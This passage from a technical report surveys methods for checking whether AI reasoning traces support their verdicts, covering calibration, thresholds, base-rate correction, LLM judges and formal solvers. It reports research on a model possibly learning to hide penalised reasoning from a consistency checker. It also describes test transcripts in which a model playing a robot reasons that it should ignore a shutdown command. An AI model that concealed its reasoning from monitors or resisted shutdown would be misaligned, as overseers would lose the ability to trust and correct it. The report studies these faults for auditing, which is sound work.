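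*AutoRubric* offers better evidence because its reward depends on the steps of a solution, not on agreement with the answer, so the model had not been trained to pass the consistency test. The share of answers that were correct but inconsistent with the reasoning was 6.7% with the answer reward alone, 3.7% with a judge that had no list of steps, and 2.0% with the full method. In a separate check for calculation errors and unfounded leaps, GPT-4o also scored the full method higher.

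*CORA*'s results differ by task. The table divides the 7-billion-parameter model's responses into four groups.

| Responses | Puzzles, answer reward only | Puzzles, *CORA* | Mathematics, answer reward only | Mathematics, *CORA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | 62.6% | 73.6% | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Consistent but wrong | 21.0% | 22.7% | 30.2% | 53.8% |
| Inconsistent but correct | 12.9% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
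| Inconsistent and wrong | 3.6% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 29.8% |

On the puzzles, most of the gain is in responses that are both consistent and correct. On mathematics, consistent but wrong responses increased almost four times as much as consistent and correct ones. Of the consistent mathematics responses, 23% were correct before and 22% after, so many more responses passed the check, but passing was no better a sign of a correct answer. (These mathematics figures imply far more inconsistency than the 15.8% and 8.3% given earlier, probably because those rates exclude responses with no extractable answer.) An auditor may still prefer a consistent wrong answer, since the trace at least shows where the model went wrong.

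Giving consistency more weight in training improved consistency scores but not accuracy. Cao and colleagues' training method compares several responses to the same question and standardises their rewards for correctness and consistency. If the two rewards are simply added and all the responses are correct, the totals differ only in consistency, and standardising magnifies even a small difference to the full reward scale. *CORA* avoids this by standardising the two rewards separately and giving consistency at most half the weight. With simple addition, inconsistency fell to about 0.5% on two benchmarks, but accuracy was lower than *CORA*'s on all five.

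Running the stricter check, which leaves out the trace's own conclusion, before and after training would directly distinguish reasoning from restating. The main experiments in these studies do not include this test. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly addresses the problem by keeping a model's reasoning, shuffling the answer options and rewarding the model if it still picks the same correct one. This improved average accuracy by 1.5 points on mathematics and 2.2 on video questions. The method prevents a model from merely matching option letters, but a trace that states the content of the right option without giving reasons could still pass.

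A more serious worry is that a model could learn to hide reasoning that would count against it. Lin and colleagues suggest that their model may have concealed complex reasoning to avoid penalties, because its responses became shorter and more general. But that would also happen if simple text were easier for the reader to interpret. The experiments therefore show superficial reasoning, but not concealment.

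Anyone auditing a model trained on a consistency reward should use a different checker from the one that supplied the reward. The two can easily overlap, as in *CORA*, where GPT-5 both labelled the checker's training data and graded the final results.

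## What does a score mean, and where should the threshold be set?

Most checkers return only a number. If the verdict "approve" scores 0.8, the auditor still has to decide whether that is high enough to leave the case alone.

What a score means and where to set the threshold depend on two separate properties, ranking and calibration. A checker ranks well if it usually scores supported verdicts higher than unsupported ones, which AUROC measures. It is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, explain that a language-model judge's score of 0.8 is calibrated only if about 80% of the cases with that score are correct, and that this can hold for one collection and fail for another. A high AUROC is no evidence of what a score of 0.8 means, because halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make a calibrated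 checker badly calibrated.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort labelled cases into bands by score, then compare the average score in each band with the share of cases that really are supported. Here is an invented example with 1,000 loan decisions:

| Score band | Decisions | Average score | Share supported | Gap | Gap, weighted by decisions |
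|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

A reliability diagram plots the average scores on the horizontal axis and the shares supported on the vertical axis. A calibrated checker's points lie on the diagonal. In this example, the points for low scores lie above the diagonal and those for high scores lie below it, so the scores are too extreme at both ends.

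The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps. If band b contains n_b of the N decisions, then

ECE = sum over all bands of (n_b / N) × |share supported in b − average score in b|

In the example this comes to 0.14. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the number of bands. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that it does not show whether the scores are overconfident or underconfident.

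A checker can also have a low ECE without being informative. In the example, 620 of the 1,000 verdicts are supported, so a checker that gave every verdict 0.62 would have an ECE of 0 without distinguishing supported verdicts from unsupported ones. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab rely mainly on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if supported, 0 if not), where lower is better. The constant checker has a Brier score of 0.236 and the miscalibrated checker in the table has one of about 0.223, so the miscalibrated checker is still slightly more informative.

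### Why an entailment score of 0.8 is not an 80% chance of support

At best, a score of 0.8 from an NLI model means that about 80% of similar pairs in its training data had the label "entailment". The pairs in an audit differ from that data in several ways.

What a score means depends most on the mix of cases. Suppose a checker is calibrated on a collection in which half the verdicts are supported, so that a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of support. In the credit data of Wu and colleagues, 17.6% of the reasons supported the wrong verdict, so the odds of support are about 4.7 to 1 before the checker is run. If supported and unsupported cases each have the same distribution of scores as in the calibration collection, the two odds multiply to about 19 to 1, and 0.8 now means a 95% chance of support. If only 1% of cases were unsupported, it would mean a 99.7% chance.

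A score's meaning also depends on how the sentence scores are combined. The loan summary with the invented house scored 0.65 on zero-shot SummaC, but its worst sentence scored 0.03, and the whole summary cannot be more likely to be supported than that sentence. With a one-sentence verdict, SummaC keeps the highest value from any sentence in the trace, so a longer trace is more likely to produce a high score by mistake. If each irrelevant sentence has a 2% chance of getting a mistaken high value, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 18% in a trace of ten such sentences and 87% in a trace of 100.

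Leaving out the neutral probability, as Wu and colleagues do, can also inflate a score. Their formula gives 0.8 to a pair that is 95% neutral, 4% entailment and 1% contradiction.

### Choosing a threshold

If the scores were calibrated, the auditor could calculate the threshold from the costs. If reading a trace costs $5 and missing an unsupported verdict costs $100, reading is worthwhile whenever the chance that the verdict is unsupported exceeds 5%, so the auditor should read every case that scores below 0.95. Without calibration, someone has to find the threshold by testing different values on labelled cases.

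Laban and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each of SummaC's six collections, using between 634 and 1,281 labelled summaries per collection. The share of consistent summaries ranged from 6.6% to 90.6%, so a single threshold might have suited some collections badly. SummaC's published accuracy therefore depends on having hundreds of labels from the collection under test, which few auditors have. *TRUE* also tuned thresholds for its accuracy figures, choosing the one that maximised √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate)), where the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that the checker wrongly flags. This rule doesn't account for the base rate, so it will not suit an auditor who has to read every flagged case.

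When labels are scarce, researchers often default to a threshold of 0.5. Wu and colleagues used it because setting aside data to tune a threshold would have left too little for training. The table shows how this affected some of their checkers before fine-tuning.

| Model | Task | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Link to the verdict | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| DeBERTa | Link to the verdict | 0.59 | 0.62 |
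| DeBERTa | Facts | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | Facts | 0.80 | 0.76 |

BART ranked the reasons better than DeBERTa did, but with a threshold of 0.5 its decisions were close to chance. On facts, DeBERTa ranked better than GPT-4o but made worse decisions. A different threshold might have reversed both results.

A score of 0.5 also means different things in different tools. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) compares faithfulness scores from three software libraries. DeepEval's scores cluster at 0 and 1, so raising its threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would probably change few decisions. UpTrain's scores also cluster at 0.4 and 0.6, so the same change would reclassify all the cases in those two clusters.

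Language-model judges differ in severity too. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate failures by coding agents from 1 to 10. In one case, an agent saved an access token that was public by design, and the reference rating was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, GPT-5.5 gave it 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave it 8. A rule of reviewing everything rated 7 or higher would send this harmless case to a person under the last two judges but not under the first. Averaging the ratings of different models brought them closer to the reference than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition doesn't remove a model's own bias. (The reference ratings came from a pipeline of language models, so the test is better evidence of how judges differ than of which one is right.)

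### Moving a threshold to a new domain

A threshold that works on one kind of text can fail on another even if the ranking stays good. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods of detecting false answers by small language models. The share of false answers ranged from 2.5% to 93% across subjects, and thresholds from one subject did not work on the others. Three of the methods rated correct answers as more suspicious than false ones. Changing the threshold doesn't fix reversed scores, so an auditor should check the direction of the scores first.

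Good checkers also have trouble when failures are rare. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a decision model near the top of LLM-AggreFact. On a set of conversations with only 12 bad cases, Jev had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.976, but its F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.522.

Afrin and Shihab examined 1,176 cases of calibrating a judge's scores on one subject and applying that calibration to another. A change in how often the answers were correct barely predicted whether the calibration would fail. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without either labels from that domain or assumptions about how it differs from the old one.

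### How well calibrated are current checkers?

Recent measurements of calibration vary widely. Cherif reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.368 for an NLI-based detector, with 74% of its scores in the top band. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares claims in biographies by five language models with the models' responses. Scores based on entailment had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 for scores that required only an absence of contradiction. The treatment of neutral cases therefore affects calibration as well as detection.

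General models often do worse when they act as judges. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on how the researchers obtained its confidence. Many of its confidence scores were between 90% and 100%, but it was right far less often. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models tend to be overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting hallucinations, and underconfident on easy questions. For five reasoning models from 2025, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

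Training for calibration seems to help. Jev's ECE was between 0.066 and 0.116 on LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits, a collection of edited summaries. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a judge's internal activations. This gave better calibration than asking the judge how confident it was or running it many times, and used about a tenth of the computing power. The probe requires access to these activations, which most commercial models do not offer.

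None of these tests covered judging whether a verdict follows from a trace. Checkers do worse at this than at checking facts, so their calibration on it may well be worse too.

### Repairing scores with labelled cases

Several methods convert raw scores into better calibrated ones. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score s by one number, T:

new score = σ( log(s / (1 − s)) / T )

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. A T above 1 makes scores less extreme. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, 0.10 becomes 0.25, and 0.50 stays the same. In the table of 1,000 loan decisions, this would reduce the ECE from 0.14 to about 0.045.

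Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a checker that scores every rejection too low. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. The added number can also adjust for a different base rate. Neither method changes the ranking as long as the multiplier is positive.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces every score in a range with the share of labelled cases in that range that were supported, and merges neighbouring ranges if the higher one has a lower share. In the table, the shares already rise from band to band, so each band would take its own share as its new score. But each range needs enough labels. If 80% of 20 cases in a range are supported, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way. With 100 cases, it is still about 8 points.

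A few labels from the right domain can be more useful than many from another. Afrin and Shihab fitted a temperature to only 16 labelled answers from the new subject. This scored 0.09 on their measure of how often recalibration does harm, compared with 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted to the old subject. Each test used only 24 further answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

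Conformal methods do not try to make scores into probabilities. They set a threshold that limits how many bad cases the checker misses. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) uses one to detect hallucinations. Adapted to verdicts, with a limit of 10% on missed cases, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 verdicts that people have labelled unsupported, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and take the tenth as the threshold.
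3. Flag every new verdict that scores the same or lower.

Suppose a new unsupported verdict is exchangeable with the 99, meaning it is equally likely to take any rank among all 100. Then the checker misses it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of at most 10%.

The guarantee does not cover false alarms. A checker that assigned random scores would satisfy it by flagging about 90% of all cases. The method also needs known bad cases, and *The Semantic Illusion* used about 600 per dataset. If 1% of a bank's decisions were inconsistent, an auditor would have to read about 60,000 decisions to find 600 bad ones. Creating bad cases by swapping verdicts takes much less work, but then the guarantee applies only to mismatches that resemble swapped verdicts.

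### What share of the flags is right?

Suppose a checker has a realistic recall of 0.71 and an assumed false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows its results on 10,000 decisions at three base rates. The highest, 17.6%, comes from the credit study.

| Inconsistent decisions | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,760 (17.6%) | 1,250 | 412 | 75% |
| 100 (1%) | 71 | 495 | 13% |
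| 10 (0.1%) | 7 | 500 | 1% |

At a base rate of 1%, seven out of eight flags are false alarms, and an auditor who treated every flag as a finding would report almost six times as many mismatches as the model produced.

### Estimating the overall rate

Even when most flags are wrong, an auditor can estimate how many decisions are inconsistent. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

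flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

At a base rate of 1%, the checker flags 566 of the 10,000 decisions, or 5.66%. The formula then gives (0.0566 − 0.05) / (0.71 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct base rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates.

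The result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when inconsistency is rare. In the next table, the actual false-positive rate is 5%, but the auditor may assume a different rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimate when the true rate is 17.6% | Estimate when the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20.0% | 3.9% |
| 4% | 18.8% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 17.6% | 1.0% |
| 6% | 16.3% | −0.5% |
| 7% | 15.0% | −2.1% |

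A one-point error in the false-positive rate hardly matters in the middle column, but in the last column it either more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative. With 200 labelled good decisions, the margin of error for that rate is about three points either way, and reducing it to one point takes about 1,800.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these errors grow as the checker gets weaker, meaning as the difference between its recall and false-positive rate shrinks. In the example that difference is 0.66, so a one-point error in the flagged rate shifts the estimate by 1.5 points. A balanced accuracy of 0.62, like DeBERTa's on the link to the verdict, corresponds to a difference of 0.24 and a shift of about four points. GPT-4o's 0.51 corresponds to a difference of 0.02 and a shift of 50 points, which makes the correction useless.

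Simply labelling a random sample and counting the bad cases may be more precise. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which each approach wins, and none of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots was good enough to beat human labels alone. By their formula, if the auditor has 200 random labels and the example's checker has run on a very large collection, the margins of error are roughly these:

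| True rate | Counting the 200 labels | Correcting the flagged rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | ±5.3 points | ±5.8 points |
| 1% | ±1.4 points | ±4.7 points |

The correction is more attractive when one set of labels can be reused across many audits. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid if the base rate changes, as long as recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ a lot between models. He compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, using the same error rates to correct the judge's marks for both. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate, but the corrected results put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. An auditor who compares two models' rates of inconsistency,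 or one model before and after training, therefore needs labels for each model or version.

With separate labels, Fiedler prefers PPI++. It starts from the rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the share flagged in the whole collection and the share flagged in the sample. The fraction is smaller for a worse checker, so a poor checker does little harm to the estimate. On the biology questions, PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at about three times its true size.

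### When people disagree about the labels

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about whether a conclusion follows. Jacovi and colleagues had five people label each step in REVEAL. They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, so annotators disagreed about logical steps about 54% as often as they would have by chance.

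Jacovi and colleagues set an answer aside as indecisive if fewer than three annotators agreed on the label for any step. This removed 18% of the answers. Among the 52 disputed logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, 31% an unclear reference and 29% an invalid inference earlier in the answer. (A step could have more than one problem.) The verifiers' results on REVEAL come from the remaining answers, so they exclude many borderline cases an auditor would have to handle. The excluded answers were also longer, averaging 5.1 steps instead of 3.4, which suggests that people would disagree even more about the long traces of current models.

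Labelling mistakes also distort the error rates. Suppose that two in every 100 sample decisions labelled "supported" are really unsupported. The checker correctly flags 71% of those, but the auditor counts these flags as false alarms, so the measured false-positive rate is 6.3% instead of 5%. If 1% of the decisions in a collection are inconsistent, the corrected estimate would then fall below zero.

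More annotators help, but Laban and colleagues cite a study in which high agreement required as many as eight per summary. An auditor can also keep "unclear" as a separate label and report the rate twice, counting the unclear cases first as supported and then as unsupported. The auditor can also compare scores with the share of annotators who accept a verdict. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, covers this as calibration to human uncertainty.

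### Controls to run before an audit

Three easy controls can reveal a bad checker before anyone relies on it. They start from decisions that people have already judged well supported.

| Control | Change | Expected result | Likely problem if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped verdict | Replace "approve" with "reject", or the reverse | The score drops below the threshold | The checker misses even plain reversals |
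| Blanked reasoning | Delete the trace but keep the question and the policy | The checker finds no support | The score comes from the verdict's wording, the rest of the premise or the checker's own knowledge |
| Removed closing line | Delete every statement of the verdict but keep the reasons | The score stays high | The checker matches conclusions and ignores reasons |

Swapping verdicts gives an estimate of recall without further labelling, but the estimate is probably optimistic because real mismatches can be subtler. *The Semantic Illusion* uses its swapped-answer data only as a sanity check. An auditor should swap verdicts in both directions, since the word "reject" may affect scores differently from "approve". For the test that removes the closing line, people must first confirm that the remaining reasons are enough to support the verdict, because if they aren't, a lower score may be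 correct.

Artificial controls cannot replace a labelled sample from the collection under audit, with traces from the same model and verdicts in the same wording. The auditor should use some of the labels to choose the threshold and others to measure the error rates, because a threshold looks better than it is on the cases used to choose it. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates with confidence intervals.

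If inconsistency is rare, a random sample contains too few inconsistent decisions to measure recall. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 200 would include about two. The auditor can instead sample flagged and unflagged decisions separately. Reading 200 of the example's 566 flagged decisions gives a direct estimate of how many flags are right, without needing the false-positive rate. Missed cases are much harder to count. Even if the auditor reads 200 of the 9,434 unflagged decisions and finds none inconsistent, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged decisions could still be inconsistent. That would be about 140 missed cases against 71 caught, so the checker's recall could be as low as one third.

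## Do language-model judges and formal solvers do better?

A general language model can read a whole trace, recognise that "But wait" withdraws a conclusion, and explain its decision. Language-model judges catch most plain reversals but often miss contradictions and gaps within the reasoning. A formal solver reliably determines whether a conclusion follows from a set of formulas, but a language model must first translate the trace into formulas, and this step introduces many errors.

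### A scanner for unsupported answers

Santano's scanner comes closest to a ready-made tool for this task. It runs in InspectScout, an open-source program for analysing transcripts of AI agents. A language-model judge receives the question, the trace and the answer. It marks cases with no answer as not applicable, then checks the rest for Santano's six kinds of mismatch in this order: absent reasoning, contradictory reasoning, apparent confusion, reversal, abandonment and perfunctory reasoning. It applies the first label that fits, or labels the transcript consistent if none does.

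The fixed order is meant to stop the judge from choosing a familiar label, such as reversal, when a rarer one fits better. The order affects only the label, because all six faults count as inconsistent.

To test the scanner, Santano used 60 transcripts in which DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to scenarios about self-preservation, power-seeking and deception. Some were left unaltered as consistent examples, and others were edited to create a fault. In one, the model played a warehouse robot and reasoned that it should ignore a shutdown command. Santano replaced its answer with one that accepts the command. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge:

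| Kind of transcript | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 15 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Reversal | 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Abandonment | 7 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Contradictory reasoning | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Absent reasoning | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Not applicable | 8 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Edge cases | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
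| Overall | 60 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The overall F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.55 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's recall was only 0.39, but it often failed to produce output in the required format, so the low score may be a poor measure of its judgment.

The zero for contradictory reasoning means the judge gave none of those five transcripts the right label, though it may still have flagged some under another label. Santano suggests that the edits may have been too subtle, or that coherence is a matter of degree.

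These figures are rough. Each fault has only four to seven transcripts, so a single case changes recall by 14 to 25 percentage points. Some of the figures also don't match the counts, since 75% of seven transcripts is not a whole number, and neither is 83% of five. The figures would fit if four of the categories each contained one more transcript, perhaps because Santano also counted edge cases under the fault they resembled. Santano also chose the judge after many rounds of revising the scanner, apparently on the same 60 transcripts, which tends to make scores higher than they would be on new ones.

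### What the scanner flagged in real transcripts

Santano then ran the scanner on unaltered transcripts from three safety evaluations. It flagged between 0% and 26% of them, depending on the model and the test. On open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1% of the transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% of those from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Rates were mostly higher on multiple-choice questions about the models' own situation. Santano attributes this to models treating reasoning as a formality when they only have to give a letter.

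Incomplete records may explain much of the difference. Gemini had the highest rate, 26%, mostly for perfunctory reasoning. But Google supplied only summaries of Gemini's traces, and a summary of thorough reasoning can look thin. DeepSeek had the next highest rate, 17%, mostly for absent reasoning. In the example Santano prints, the transcript contains no trace, so the answer has nothing to be inconsistent with. An auditor should count such cases separately.

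At least one flag is debatable even with the full trace. In the space-mission case, the scanner reported abandonment because the model's refusal left out the planned remarks on ethics. But the trace ends with a decision to give "a brief refusal", and the model gave one. The judge quoted that line in its justification and still flagged the case with high confidence.

The 60 test transcripts can't show how common such false alarms are. The judge passed all 15 consistent ones, but that result is still compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 18%. The 1% flag rates on moral questions suggest that false alarms are much rarer on that kind of text, at least for two of the models.

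### Checking one step or the whole chain

Judges do better when they know which step to check. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 math solutions in which people had approved every step. They had a language model replace one step in the middle of each with a plausible version that does not follow. Three judges from 2025 looked for the error, first with only the suspect step and the steps before it, then with the whole solution. Mittal and Arike measured false alarms by running the same tests on unaltered solutions.

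| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: errors caught | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

o4-mini's balanced accuracy was about 91% on single steps. That is encouraging because an auditor also knows which step to check, the one from the trace to the verdict. When o4-mini judged whole solutions, however, it flagged two in five flawless ones. It located the altered step exactly in only 68% of cases, and the other two judges did worse.

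All three judges scored solutions with missing reasoning too high. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness on average. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, so the size of the error is uncertain. Even so, judges like these would probably pass many perfunctory traces.

### Tests with newer judges

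*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the newest general model in these studies. One of its tests covers logical inconsistency, including conclusions that conflict with their premises. The test uses 891 documents, about half with a planted contradiction, and 755 reasoning chains that people annotated for the ROSCOE project. The annotators marked a clear contradiction in 89 of the chains.

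| Judge | Documents: balanced accuracy | Chains: balanced accuracy | Chains: contradictions missed | Chains: false alarms | Cost per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.7% | 65.2% | 63% | 7% | $2.72 |
| Perplexity Decider | 75.0% | 67.2% | 58% | 7% | $0.02 |
| Clef | 62.9% | 64.5% | 62% | 9% | $0.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.2% | 61.1% | 70% | 8% | $0.08 |
| d1 | 58.9% | 59.7% | 76% | 4% | $0.03 |
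| Jev | 68.5% | 57.7% | 81% | 4% | $0.04 |

On the chains, every judge missed more than half of the contradictions. Judging from GPT-6 Sol's rates, only about two in five of its flags were correct. All six judges performed close to chance on chains without arithmetic.

The test may be part of the problem. The annotators' question also mentioned incoherent reasoning, so some of the 89 chains may contain no strict contradiction. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, and they tried only one prompt for each task. Their results show that a bare yes-or-no question is unreliable even with a recent model, but a judge that works through the chain before deciding might do much better.

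Some planted errors are also harder to detect than others. Decider caught 91% of the document contradictions created by adding a sentence, but only 32% of those created by replacing one. High scores on transcripts with conspicuous edits may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method detects subtler faults.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

An unsupported verdict is hardest to notice when it is correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write answers with a particular kind of explanation, then asked the same model whether its text fitted the description. They corrected the scores for chance. Converted back to ordinary percentages, with 50% as chance, the averages are:

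| What the model had to write | How often it later agreed that it had done so |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | 83% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 90% |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 79% |
| Right answer, incomplete reason | 46% |

The models usually recognised a wrong reason behind a right answer, but not an incomplete one. This matches *C2-Faith*, where judges were lenient about missing steps. However, nobody checked whether each explanation had the intended fault, which weakens this evidence. GPT-5 scored no better than chance on right answers with wrong reasons, which could mean that it judged badly or that it failed to write a wrong reason. The expected reply was also always "yes", so a model that tends to agree would score well.

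The prompt's example of incomplete reasoning is faulty. It concludes that 11 is prime because it isn't divisible by 2 or 3. This reasoning is sufficient, since every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, but Mancoridis and Hitzig consider it incomplete because it leaves out divisors such as 5. A good judge should have rejected the label "incomplete".

The study also gives a reason not to let a model check its own work. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical errors that physicians had identified. This result is tentative because it comes from only ten models, but it suggests that a model's agreement with its own work is poor evidence that the work is right.

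### Comparing the stated answer with the implied one

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the reader method, in which a second system infers the verdict from the explanation alone. Four small open models chose a category for each breast X-ray, gave a confidence score and then wrote a one-sentence explanation. A rule-based program searched the explanation for a named category or a standard phrase that implies one, such as "no abnormality".

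On 120 hand-labelled explanations, the program matched the human label 80.8% of the time and a language-model judge matched it 82.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 for the program and 0.80 for the judge. For standardised categories, simple rules can therefore do almost as well as a judge, and they cost almost nothing to run. On about 8,000 further explanations, the program and the judge agreed only 71% of the time. Most disagreements were over explanations that described a finding without naming a category.

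The researchers report that answers and explanations mostly agreed, and that the most common result on BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammograms, was that both were wrong. But their "both wrong" group requires only that neither matches the correct category. If the correct category were 0, an answer of 2 with an explanation that implies 4 would count as agreement. Answers and explanations may therefore disagree more often than reported.

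One pair of responses shows another gap, in a case where the correct category was 0, meaning the assessment is incomplete. One model correctly answered 0 but described a normal breast, which calls for category 1. Another gave the same normal reading and answered 1, which was wrong but supported by its reasoning. The researchers count the first response as an agreement between answer and explanation, even though its findings contradict its answer. Checking a loan verdict only against the last line of the trace has the same weakness.

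### A similar name for a different measure

Rationale Consistency measures how well a judge's reasons match people's reasons, not whether the judge's reasons support its verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and list their reasons. They split human experts' explanations into separate points and calculated the share of those points that the model also made, matching each model reason to at most one expert point. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4.

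In one example, two models compared sets of short advertisements, and both preferred the same set as the experts. OpenAI's o3 made three of the experts' four points, including that the other set broke the length limit. The smaller o3-mini made none of them and praised the emoji and formatting. Its Rationale Consistency was therefore 0, even though its reasons supported its verdict. The measure can help an auditor choose a judge, but it can't detect verdicts that the judge's own reasons don't support.

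### How a solver checks a verdict

A formal solver needs the trace and the verdict as logical formulas. If a stands for the applicant, the loan example becomes:

- Income(a): the applicant's income covers the repayments.
- ¬Missed(a): the applicant has not missed a payment.
- ∀x (Income(x) ∧ ¬Missed(x) → Approve(x)): the bank approves everyone who meets both conditions.
- Reject(a): the verdict.

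The solver also needs the rule ∀x ¬(Approve(x) ∧ Reject(x)), meaning that the bank can't both approve and reject the same applicant. To a solver, "Approve" and "Reject" are just names, so without this rule the trace would be neutral towards the verdict. The check then works like this:

1. Test whether all the premises can be true together. If they can't, the reasoning contradicts itself and any verdict would follow, so stop.
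2. Add the opposite of the verdict, ¬Reject(a). If the formulas can no longer all be true, the trace entails the verdict. Here they can, so it doesn't.
3. Add the verdict itself, Reject(a), in place of its opposite. If the formulas can't all be true, the trace contradicts the verdict. This happens here, because the premises imply Approve(a).
4. If the formulas can be true in both cases, the trace is neutral.

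A formal solver's result needs no threshold, unlike an entailment checker's score. The solver also handles negation and combinations of several sentences exactly, provided the formulas are right.

### Two systems that check traces this way

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check each step of a trace against the steps before it. If a step does not follow, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense. Their example concerns a rule that children under 21 qualify for a benefit if they live with a parent:

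| Step in the trace | What the system adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same facts, from the question | Follows |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the year minus the birth year (common sense) | Follows |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies. | The rule for children under 21, from the document | Follows |
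| Charlie qualifies. | Nothing | Follows |

If the last step were that Charlie does not qualify, the solver would find a contradiction. The system labels a step "ungrounded" if no suitable premises support it, and "untranslatable" if the language model can't express it in the available logic.

Formal results are easy to misjudge by eye. The researchers state that the solver would find a contradiction if the second step were that Charlie is at most 15. But the added premise shows only that he is at most 18, so he could still be 15 or younger. With the formulas as printed, the step would be unsupported, not contradicted.

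The next table gives the main results, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the translation.

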